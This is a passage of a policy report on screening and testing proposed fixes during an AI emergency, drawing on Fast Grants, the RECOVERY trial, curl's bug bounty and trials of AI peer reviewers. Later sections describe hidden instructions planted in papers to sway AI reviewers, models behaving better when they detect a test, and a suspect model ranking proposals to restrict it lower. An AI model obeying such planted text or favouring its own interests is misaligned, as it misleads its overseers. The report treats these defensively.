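The average application took 35 days to reach a final funding decision, which would be too slow for most AI emergencies. The viability panel usually gave its view within a day or two, and the deep dive took 14 days on average, somewhat longer than planned. Most of the other 20 days or so were spent scheduling meetings and waiting for NIH to decide. The money for a four-week phase could then take another six weeks to arrive. A developer or ministry would probably save more time by settling in advance who can approve a fix than by reading proposals faster.

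A panel whose members all read every application can handle only a few hundred. At ten minutes per proposal, each member would need more than 80 ten-hour days to read all 5,000 proposals about the faulty model. If a clerk grouped the duplicates and a quick screen cut the rest to about 54 ideas, eight people could each read all of them in nine hours.

In an AI emergency, a deep dive could be a phone call. Someone who calls the hospital engineer can find out in half an hour whether the model has another route to the patient records and who would enter the data by hand, details that a written proposal might leave out.

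### Fast Grants

Fast Grants, a private scheme for COVID-19 research, did much less checking. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched it in April 2020, about ten days after they thought of it. In an article for Future, an online magazine, they say that scientists could fill in the form in under half an hour and that the first grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks.

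The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 in a week, with almost no spam. Eight days after the announcement, they had made 40 awards and turned down nearly 4,000 applications, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). In the end, they received more than 6,000 applications and made over 260 grants, about one for every 23 applications, with more than $50 million from donors.

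Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, which comes to four to eight minutes in total per application. They could work so fast partly because the founders had restricted eligibility to scientists who ran their own laboratory or research programme and were already working on COVID-19, so every applicant knew the subject. At least three reviewers read each application that won money, but strong support from one or two was enough. The founders worried more about missing important work than about looking silly, so they chose a rule that would wrongly reject fewer applications and accepted that more of the funded projects would fail.

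The main evidence that the grants helped is a survey of recipients. The founders report that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. A news article, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), gives the first figure as 67% and the number of respondents as 80, less than a third of the recipients. The survey had no comparison group. It did not cover the thousands of rejected applicants, some of whom may have done the work with other money. Recipients also have good reason to praise the grants. The founders admit that most recipients might have raised the money eventually.

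Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, said in the same news article that whether the results were as good as those from slower funding remained an important open question. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, explained that public funders are more cautious because they spend taxpayers' money. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomes experiments in funding but complains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023) that many efforts to improve science have been made with good intentions "but without good evidence". According to the same article, the US National Science Foundation has made rapid grants since 1990, so the idea was not entirely new.

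Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, largely because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. A fast filter in an AI emergency will be just as frustrating if accepted proposals then have to wait for somewhere to be tested.

### How hydroxychloroquine spread

In the spring of 2020, doctors gave hydroxychloroquine to a large share of their COVID-19 patients before anyone had tested it properly. It had worked against the virus in laboratory cells, doctors already knew its side effects, and patients could take it as a tablet. US regulators authorised its emergency use in March. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* cites a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York that March and April, 59% of whom received the drug. In Spain, the share of hospital patients given the drug reached about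 85% in March, according to *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024).

The first trials could not show whether the drug helped patients. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 30 patients to take the drug or go without it. A week later, the virus had cleared from 13 of the 15 who took it and 14 of the 15 who did not. This conflicted with the result of a similar trial in France. Neither result could have settled the question, because clearing the virus did not always mean that a patient recovered.

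Researchers responded by starting many more trials, most of them too small. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* found 689 trials in the first 100 days, with a median of 120 participants, and 110 of them tested hydroxychloroquine alone. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* calculates that if 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter. If 10% die, it needs 2,005 in each group. The median planned group size in randomised trials was 134.

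Running many small trials of the same drug also produces false successes. If 110 trials test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, about three will appear to show that it works, and those three are likely to get the most attention.

Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials*, followed 500 trials that started in the first half of 2020. Only 30% of the 194 trials they could assess on every criterion had a sound design, recruited patients as planned and did not repeat an earlier trial. The 30% figure is a little harsh, because their definition of a sound design excluded trials in which patients or doctors knew who was receiving the drug, such as RECOVERY, which gave the clearest answer on hydroxychloroquine.

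### The RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY is a platform trial, a continuing trial that compares several treatments under a common protocol. Its organisers randomly assign patients to one of the treatments or to usual care, and compare each treatment group with the usual-care group. They check the results at intervals and can drop a failing treatment or add a new one without setting up another trial. Ten treatments can share one usual-care group, instead of the ten groups that separate trials would need.

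The organisers kept the trial simple. Hospitals could enter most patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, and the main outcome was whether the patient died within 28 days. *Efficacy of antiviral therapies for COVID-19* lists the lack of physiological and laboratory measurements as a limitation, but collecting less data probably made it easier for busy hospitals to take part.

The hydroxychloroquine comparison involved 176 British hospitals. According to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received the drug died, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who had usual care. The results were compatible with anything from a 3% fall in the risk of death to a 23% rise, so the difference could have been chance, but the comparison was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit. For lopinavir-ritonavir, a combination of HIV drugs, the death rates were 23% with the treatment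 and 22% without. The trial also found no benefit from the antibiotic azithromycin or from the blood plasma of recovered patients.

The RECOVERY results for hydroxychloroquine and the steroid dexamethasone came in June 2020, about three months after the first patient joined the trial. The organisers announced the dexamethasone result in a press release a few days before the preprint. Glasziou and colleagues cite an estimate that dexamethasone saved 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020 (range 130,000 to 1.4 million). By their count, RECOVERY had enrolled 47,289 patients at a cost of about $2.8 million, or roughly $60 each.

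Only about 15% of British hospital patients with COVID-19 took part in the trial. Glasziou and colleagues report a calculation that, if 50% had joined, both results could have come in mid-April and saved another 2,880 lives in the UK. The trial would have needed the same number of patients, but they would have joined earlier. Britain's chief medical officers had told doctors that giving treatments outside a trial that patients could have joined was a wasted opportunity to learn. If each hospital tries its own fix for the faulty AI model without recording the results in a common form, the developer will also lose a chance to learn from them.

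RECOVERY tested hydroxychloroquine only in hospital patients, so it could not show whether the drug prevented infection or helped people with mild illness. It also tested only one dose, which *Repurposing Chloroquine Against Multiple Diseases* notes some critics thought was too high. In the same trial, dexamethasone helped patients who needed oxygen but showed no benefit for those who did not.

Doctors did not always wait for the evidence or follow it. In the United States, the share of hospital patients receiving hydroxychloroquine fell from almost half in March to about 7% in May, before RECOVERY's results came out. Use of the antiviral remdesivir rose from about 35% to 45% after a large WHO trial found that it did not reduce deaths, though an earlier trial had found it sped up recovery.

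### Choosing what to test, and who tests it

If each trial group has 900 to 2,000 patients, a country won't have enough patients to test every candidate drug. In Britain, the COVID-19 Therapeutics Advisory Panel advised the chief medical officer on which drugs the national platform trials should test. The National Institute for Health Research, which funds research in the health service, separately decided which studies counted as urgent, using a process it had developed after the 2009 flu pandemic. Researchers with an urgent study submitted a single application and could get approval within days. In countries without such a process, hundreds of trials competed for the same hospitals.

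The team with the faulty model may also have to test fixes one at a time, for example because there is only one copy of a hospital's system. If it will stop at the first fix that works, and the fixes' chances of working are independent, it should start with the one with the highest chance of success per hour of testing. Suppose one fix has a 20% chance and takes eight hours to test, while another has a 5% chance and takes one hour. The first has a 2.5% chance per hour and the second 5%, so the team should start with the second, even though it is less likely to work. Testing then takes 8.6 hours on average, compared with 8.8 in the other order. The saving is small with two fixes but larger over a long list.

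Who does the testing also matters. In October 2021 RADx Tech started a programme called ITAP for COVID-19 tests that companies already sold in other countries. ITAP ran the laboratory and clinical studies itself, using a protocol it had agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA could then authorise a test within days of receiving the results. NIH reports that ITAP helped twelve home tests gain authorisation and accounted for about half the increase in US testing capacity. Because ITAP produced its own data, nobody had to trust a manufacturer's figures. The FDA also had less to question in the results because it had already accepted the method.

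### Testing competing fixes to an AI model

A developer or an AI institute could do something similar for AI emergencies by building a test environment in advance, to test competing fixes against the same failures. It would contain a copy of the model and imitations of the tools it uses, such as a hospital record system filled with invented patients. When an emergency begins, engineers would add recorded sessions in which the harm occurred, then replay them with each proposed fix and with the unchanged model for comparison. They would also replay ordinary sessions, because a fix that makes the model refuse every request would stop the harm but be useless to a hospital.

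Something similar exists for ordinary software. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs. A repair had to prevent the original input from triggering the flaw and keep the program's normal functions working. The flaws were in conventional code, which usually fails the same way each time. But a language model can respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a repair works.

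Suppose the harm occurs in one of every 200 replayed sessions. A fix that does nothing then has a 61% chance of getting through 100 sessions without harm, because 0.995 to the power of 100 is about 0.61. Its chance of getting through 600 sessions is 5%. If the team tests 50 useless fixes on 600 sessions each, two or three will pass by luck. If the team then runs the survivors on another 600 sessions, there is about a one in nine chance that at least one useless fix remains.

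The engineers can run many copies of the model at once, so this might take hours, whereas RECOVERY needed months. Sharing a comparison group saves less effort here than in medicine, since sessions are much easier to obtain than patients. The main advantage is fairness. If the proposers each tested their own fix, one fix might look better only because its proposer had chosen easy sessions.

The developer, the ministry and the institute should agree beforehand on what counts as harm, how many clean sessions a fix needs and who can approve it. The testers should also keep some of the recorded failures to themselves. Otherwise somebody could write a fix that blocks only the recorded sessions.

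### What such a test can miss

The environment can replay only failures that somebody has noticed and recorded. If all the recordings come from hospitals, a fix may pass every test but still leave the banks' payments exposed, much as dexamethasone helped only some patients. The testers also have to measure the right thing. The early hydroxychloroquine trials measured virus in swabs, and an AI team could make a similar mistake by checking whether the model's replies look normal rather than whether records have changed.

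An imitation hospital system also lacks the old software, odd settings and hurried users of a real one. Some models behave better when the input contains signs of a test, so a fix can look more effective than it is. Replaying known failures will not expose a second fault that an attacker has hidden in a proposed fix, or damage that takes weeks to appear. A fix that passes should therefore go first to one hospital, where staff can check the records by hand, and then to a few more.

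The team will need to repeat the tests as conditions change. RADx Tech had a task force that checked existing COVID-19 tests against each new variant of the virus. Engineers should likewise rerun the replays after any update to the model or the software around it.

### Whether panels favour familiar names

People who have to decide quickly may rely on names they know. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles charities and campaign groups, repeats this criticism of Fast Grants. The founders of Fast Grants had expected to find good work outside the most prestigious universities, and gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution. They were surprised that a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty universities.

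This doesn't prove favouritism, because those institutions may also have sent a large fraction of the applications. But the eligibility rules favoured insiders, since only heads of laboratories or research programmes could apply. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants* reports that the organisers planned to publicise a second call to women and scientists of colour. That could bring in different applicants, but it would not change how reviewers judged them.

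RADx Tech relied on a different kind of insider. Nearly three quarters of the senior people running its deep dives had over 30 years' experience in medical technology. They knew why products usually fail, but people with that much experience may also dismiss an approach they have never seen work. The programme barred them from investing in or working for the companies it supported. This dealt with financial interests but could not remove any preference for familiar ideas.

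One remedy is to hide names at the first reading, as Scott suggested for ideas from within the Navy. A clerk could remove the sender's name and employer but keep a line on their role and what they observed. Readers should have that line because it may contain evidence, for example that the sender works on an affected ward and saw the model delete a record. This would work less well for the developer's own staff, whose proposals may identify them by mentioning internal systems.

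Having new readers reread a random sample of the rejected proposals helps to check a screen's accuracy. It can also reveal bias if the new readers don't know who sent each proposal. For example, if they would pass 5% of the rejects from well-known laboratories but 20% of those from unknown senders, the first readers were probably too hard on the unknown senders, and the team should have the rest of that group's rejects reread.

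Senders can correct some errors if they can appeal. The Naval Consulting Board's experience with argumentative inventors suggests that appeals need limits. RADx Tech's resubmissions are a good model because the panel asked for specific missing information. A developer could allow one appeal per proposal, and only with new evidence, such as a log that shows the triggering condition. If a tenth of the rejected senders appealed, forty readers could review the appeals in about two hours.

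A shared test environment would probably do more than any of these measures to reduce the influence of senders' names, because an unknown sender's fix would be tested on the same sessions as one from the developer's own engineers. If a fix takes only a few minutes to set up, the team can test it without asking a panel whether it looks promising. But someone still has to turn a three-line message into a fix that engineers can run, and the team may again favor familiar names when deciding which messages are worth that work.

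## AI-written submissions and AI reviewers

An AI model could do some of this work by turning every sender's message into a fix or a test that engineers can run. But AI also lets anyone write a long, plausible technical message in a minute, which increases the number of proposals. Software projects have had to deal with both effects, because they ask strangers to report security flaws and have few people to check the reports.

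### What happened at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars and other devices run some thirty billion copies of it. From 2019 the project paid a reward, known as a bug bounty, to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the early effect of AI in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By July 2025 curl was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", confident AI-written text about flaws that did not exist, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine.

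Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg reported that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, at least as high as before AI. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

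The rewards ended at about the same time as AI models improved, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to this. That March, submissions to Bugcrowd, a company that runs paid bounties, more than quadrupled in three weeks, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The contrast with curl suggests that money attracted some of the bad reports, though Bugcrowd's clients differ from curl in other ways.

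Better reports also made more work. When curl received two reports a week and 5% described real flaws, it had about one flaw to fix every ten weeks. By late May 2026, more than one report arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). With 15% of reports describing real flaws, that means about one flaw to fix each week. For each one, somebody has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this and worried about his colleagues' health.

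Stenberg announced that curl would accept no security reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report only serious flaws privately and the rest in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

The share of useful reports at curl roughly tripled within a few months. A team that had learned in January to reject anything that sounded like AI would have rejected most of the reports of real flaws in April. Software that detects AI-written text would not have helped. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labelled human writing as AI-written if the author had used AI to polish it. In an AI emergency,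 most of the good proposals will probably be AI-written too.

### Flaws that AI systems reported themselves

Some of the reports to curl came from AI companies' own scans. In May 2026 the team received a report produced with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent some hours checking them and agreed that one was a vulnerability.

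In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl team 45 findings at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged that three were not bugs. The remaining one had the facts backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, but the system had exaggerated the severity of most of them.

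The same service had also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. A researcher at Anthropic reported it on 15 September and included a ready-made environment in which anyone could reproduce it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A team that had stopped reading AI-generated reports because most were exaggerated would have missed this one.

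### Limits on submissions

Several organisations have responded by accepting fewer submissions. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April 2026 because of low-quality reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking new submissions for a different reason. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund's operator said AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them.

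Scientific conferences have the same difficulty. Submissions to ICML, a large machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. ICML required qualified authors who submitted papers to review other people's. CVPR, a computer vision conference, limited each author to 25 papers in 2025. IJCAI, a general AI conference, introduced a $100 submission fee for 2026, waived for papers whose authors had submitted no others. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them.

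Open-source projects more often allow AI but require contributors to disclose its use and take responsibility for the result. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which contributors disclosed AI use more often in projects with such policies. Curl's experience was different, possibly because its reporters stood to lose a reward.

Fees and quotas would work badly in an AI emergency. They might put off a hospital engineer with one useful idea and little time, while an attacker could pay the fee or get around the quota by using many names. Asking for evidence seems better. Stenberg advises people who report software flaws to begin with a few sentences in their own words about what is wrong and what harm it does. He argues that anyone who can't write these sentences doesn't yet understand the flaw. He also asks for a reproducer, a small program that makes the flaw appear, and if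 possible a patch.

Stenberg's experience also supports a limit on appeals. One reporter wanted an official vulnerability number for a bug that curl had fixed in December 2025 but considered harmless. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the numbers. Between February and June, MITRE asked curl three times for its reasons, received much the same answer each time, and finally agreed with curl.

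### More code than people can review

The problem also arises inside companies, where submissions come from colleagues rather than strangers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

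The company coped by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

This did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects and are weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

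Other evidence suggests that AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to approve after the first human review. A developer in an emergency should therefore expect its engineers to produce more fixes than their colleagues can check, even before outside proposals arrive.

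### Trials of AI reviewers

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed papers in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, which included checking the mathematics and assessing the quality of the experiments, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation, and each paper also had at least two human reviewers.

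Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey forms. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in spotting technical errors. They also found that the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused too much on minor points. About half of the reviewers agreed that the AI had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

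Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The full system found 64% of them, while the same model given a single instruction to review the paper found 43%. The full system found 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance. Biswas and colleagues didn't measure how often the system would find fault with sound papers, so the test can't show how many it would wrongly reject. People miss planted errors too. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw the organisers had inserted.

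Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, instead asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
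|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. The rules may partly explain this difference in importance, since the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to choose, while people averaged nearly nine. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing the customs of a small field, losing track of long documents or exaggerating minor faults. Not knowing such customs would matter in the case of the faulty model, because few people outside a hospital know how its staff work around the record system.

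All these models are from 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Current models probably have lower error rates, but nobody can tell how much lower without repeating the tests.

In 2026 ICML ran a randomised trial of rules for how human reviewers could use AI, which did not test the AI's own judgement. Some reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their text, and others could not use it at all. Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under one policy and 26.5% under the other. In a later survey, though, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their rules forbade. An emergency team that tells its readers not to delegate their judgement to a chatbot should expect some of the busiest to do it anyway.

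### Predicting which ideas will work

Reviewers mostly judge finished work, but an emergency team wants to know which untested fix will succeed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two ideas had performed better in experiments, using 1,585 pairs of ideas from AI research papers. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on thousands of similar pairs and able to look up related papers was right 77% of the time. Without such training, even OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, did no better than guessing. On ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64% and human experts 49%. The system also scored 64% on unpublished ideas.

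Luo and colleagues found something similar in neuroscience in 2024. Their models and a group of neuroscientists each read two versions of a study's summary and had to pick the one with the real result. The models were right 81% of the time and the scientists 63%.

In both tests, one of the two answers had to be right. If only one proposal in a thousand is useful, a system that is right about 77% of pairs will still rank many useless proposals above a good one. The models had also learned from thousands of published studies, but there may be no record of anything like the new fault. Such predictions could still help a team decide which of its ten or twenty remaining fixes to test first.

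### Using AI on the 5,000 proposals

AI could read all 5,000 proposals about the faulty model within a day, at a cost too small for any developer to notice. It is less clear whether AI should reject any of them. *AiraXiv* (2026) compares AI review scores with experts' decisions on the same papers. A randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher AI score than a randomly chosen rejected one 78% of the time. Suppose an AI screen separated useful proposals from useless ones equally well, and the two groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width. To keep 80% of the useful proposals, the team would have to let through about 40% of the useless ones, or 2,000 proposals. In the earlier example, humans who spent ten minutes reading each proposal let through only 5% of the useless ones.

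The screen might do better than this, since a working fix and a hopeless one probably differ more than an accepted and a rejected paper do. The expert decisions on those papers were also partly arbitrary, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. But until the team knows how accurate its screen is, it would be safer to use the scores to decide which proposals people read first, without discarding the rest. A good proposal with a low score would have to wait, but people would still reach it if the emergency lasted long enough.

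AI seems better suited to finding duplicates. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, and it recognised 87% of the matching pairs and 97% of the different ones. That isn't accurate enough to replace the clerk when there are 5,000 proposals, which form about 12.5 million pairs. A 3% error rate would produce some 400,000 false matches, and if software joined every pair the model matched, nearly all the proposals would end up in one group. The model should suggest likely matches, and a person should check them before anybody sets a proposal aside as a duplicate.

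### Claims that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much better filter, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks.

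People still have to check that the statement at the top of a Lean proof is the one they wanted proved, but this is a tiny part of the text. Once they have done so, a filter like this can accept work from anyone, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however convincing it sounds.

Most proposals in an AI emergency can't be checked this way. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "the model no longer harms patients", or a description of a large model that would let them prove it. The claim is also partly about what hospital staff will do. But a computer can test parts of many proposals, including the four from the first day of the imagined case.

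| Proposal | What a computer can test | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| A recent update to other software caused the fault | Whether the harm stops in replayed sessions without the update | Whether those sessions cover every kind of customer |
| Restore the previous version of the model | Whether the older version does the same harm | How much disruption the change would cause |
| Disable one tool at a time | Which tool has to be present for the harm to occur | Whether other tools could cause harm in situations nobody recorded |
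| Remove permission to change patient records | Whether the model can still change a test record another way | How long staff can enter records by hand |

A passed test is weaker evidence than a proof, but it can still resolve a question that reviewers would otherwise argue about. Anthropic's 45 findings came with reproducers, and all but four were real problems. The curl team still spent days deciding whether the problems mattered, which the reproducers did not show. That decision should be easier in an emergency, because the response team already knows what harm it is looking for and can check whether a suspected trigger produces it.

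The team should run strangers' code only in an isolated copy of the system, because the code may be an attack. It should not reject messages just because they come without code. The hospital engineer may never have written a program, but an AI model could draft a test from the engineer's description, and a software engineer would have to check it. Some of the patches that came with the 45 findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

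### Instructions hidden in a submission

An AI reviewer can mistake text in a submission for an instruction. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden messages in 17 preprints by researchers from 14 institutions. The messages, in white or tiny type that a person would not notice, told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews.

The organisers of ICML 2026 then used the same trick to catch reviewers who broke the ban on AI. They hid instructions in papers and identified several hundred reviews whose text showed that the reviewer had given the paper to a model. Models therefore followed the hidden instructions hundreds of times, though this doesn't show how often they ignored them. In an emergency, an attacker could hide an instruction, perhaps in a log file or a code comment, that tells the model to rank a harmful fix first.

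AAAI-26 kept its prompts secret to make such attacks harder. It also had a second model, o4-mini, check the finished reviews without seeing the papers, so hidden text in a paper couldn't reach that model directly. Biswas and colleagues don't report how many attacks these measures stopped. An emergency team could also convert each submission to only the text visible on the page before giving it to a model. This would remove white type but not visible false claims.

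### Reviewers that miss the same things

A second review is worth much less when reviewers tend to make the same errors, and AI reviewers appear to be more alike than people. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper and found that two different AI models made the same point in 21% of pairs, and two people in 3%. The three models came from three companies, so choosing different suppliers doesn't make reviewers independent. But most of the shared criticisms were correct, so the 21% doesn't measure how often the models make the same mistakes. AI and human reviewers agreed in only about 5% of pairs, so a person adds more to an AI review than a second AI does.

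An AI system can find flaws that others missed. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find no more flaws in curl. Within days the security company AISLE had found six, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort wrote this for AISLE, which sells the system, but the example shows that flaws can remain even when two strong AI systems find none. AISLE's success may be due to how it searched rather than which model it used.

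### Relying on the model under suspicion

The developer's engineers probably use their own model to read logs, write fixes and summarise messages. If that model is faulty, it may make mistakes in this work too. It might also rank proposals to restrict it lower than it should, because of the fault, an attacker's change or a tendency from its training. A reader who sees only the model's summaries would have no way to notice.

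This kind of circularity is already common in ordinary software work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes tools such as Copilot and Codex that both write and review code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote most changes and also reviewed most of them.

The obvious precaution is to sort the proposals with another company's model, or with a version from before the fault appeared. The team should set this up beforehand and keep a copy of the model on its own computers, because several companies' services can fail together, as they did in September 2026. The other model may share the fault if both models learned from similar data or depend on the same outside software. None of the trials above tested a reviewer on proposals about itself, so the size of this risk has not been measured.

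### Testing the AI reviewer during the emergency

A team can measure how well its screen works by planting test cases, as Biswas and colleagues did with their 783 errors. Before an emergency, it could collect proposals that solved past incidents, rewrite them to fit a new incident, and mix fifty into the incoming messages. If the screen passed forty, its estimated sensitivity would be about 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 67% to 89%. The team would learn much more from this than from rereading a hundred random rejects. Some test cases should contain hidden instructions, and others should be badly written messages from unknown senders. But the planted cases can only resemble problems somebody has already solved, so the screen may do worse on a new kind of fault.

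People should also read some of the AI's work in full. At AAAI-26, the organisers ran the main review stages on 30% of the papers and inspected the results before continuing with the rest. At the end, they read every review the second model had flagged. An emergency team could likewise inspect the AI's work on the first few hundred proposals before continuing with the rest.

Such checks tend to weaken as the workload grows. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It may help to assign the sampling to people who have no other work that day and to ask them for a written reason for each decision, so that it is easier to notice when someone has begun to approve everything.

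## Expert networks set up in advance

Even a well-tested AI screen leaves some decisions to people, such as whether a hospital can safely keep its records by hand for two days. The developer of the faulty model may need an expert to answer that question by the evening. If it only starts looking on the first day of the emergency, it has to find the person, check that they know the subject, persuade their employer to release them and ask whether they own shares in a rival. An organisation can do most of this beforehand by keeping an expert register, which lists people who have agreed to advise, with their skills and interests.

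### What an organisation can settle beforehand

| Arrangement | What to settle |
|---|---|
| Skills | What each person has actually done, such as managing permissions in a hospital record system |
| Consent | Which emergencies they would help with, for how long, and how soon they could start |
| Pay | The daily rate, who pays it and from which day |
| Release | Written permission from their employer |
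| Security clearance | Background checks for people who may need to see secret material |
| Interests | Jobs, shares, grants and close personal ties that connect them to AI companies |
| Confidentiality | What they may see, what they may publish and when |
| Contact | Two ways to reach them that do not depend on the failing system, and a deputy |
| Practice | At least one exercise a year with the people they would work with |

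The volunteer pool that publishers set up in 2020 had its reviewers' consent, but editors could not see each reviewer's expertise and hardly used the pool. Security clearance is probably the slowest part of setting up a network. In Britain, the checks for access to secret material usually take weeks, and the highest level can take months, so it is too late to begin them once a model is deleting patient records. A ministry could clear a few people in the fields with the fewest experts and give everyone else material with the secret parts removed.

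### How Britain chose its advisers in 2020

The fullest evidence on recruiting advisers in a hurry comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) covers SAGE, the committee that advises British ministers in emergencies, and similar groups in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

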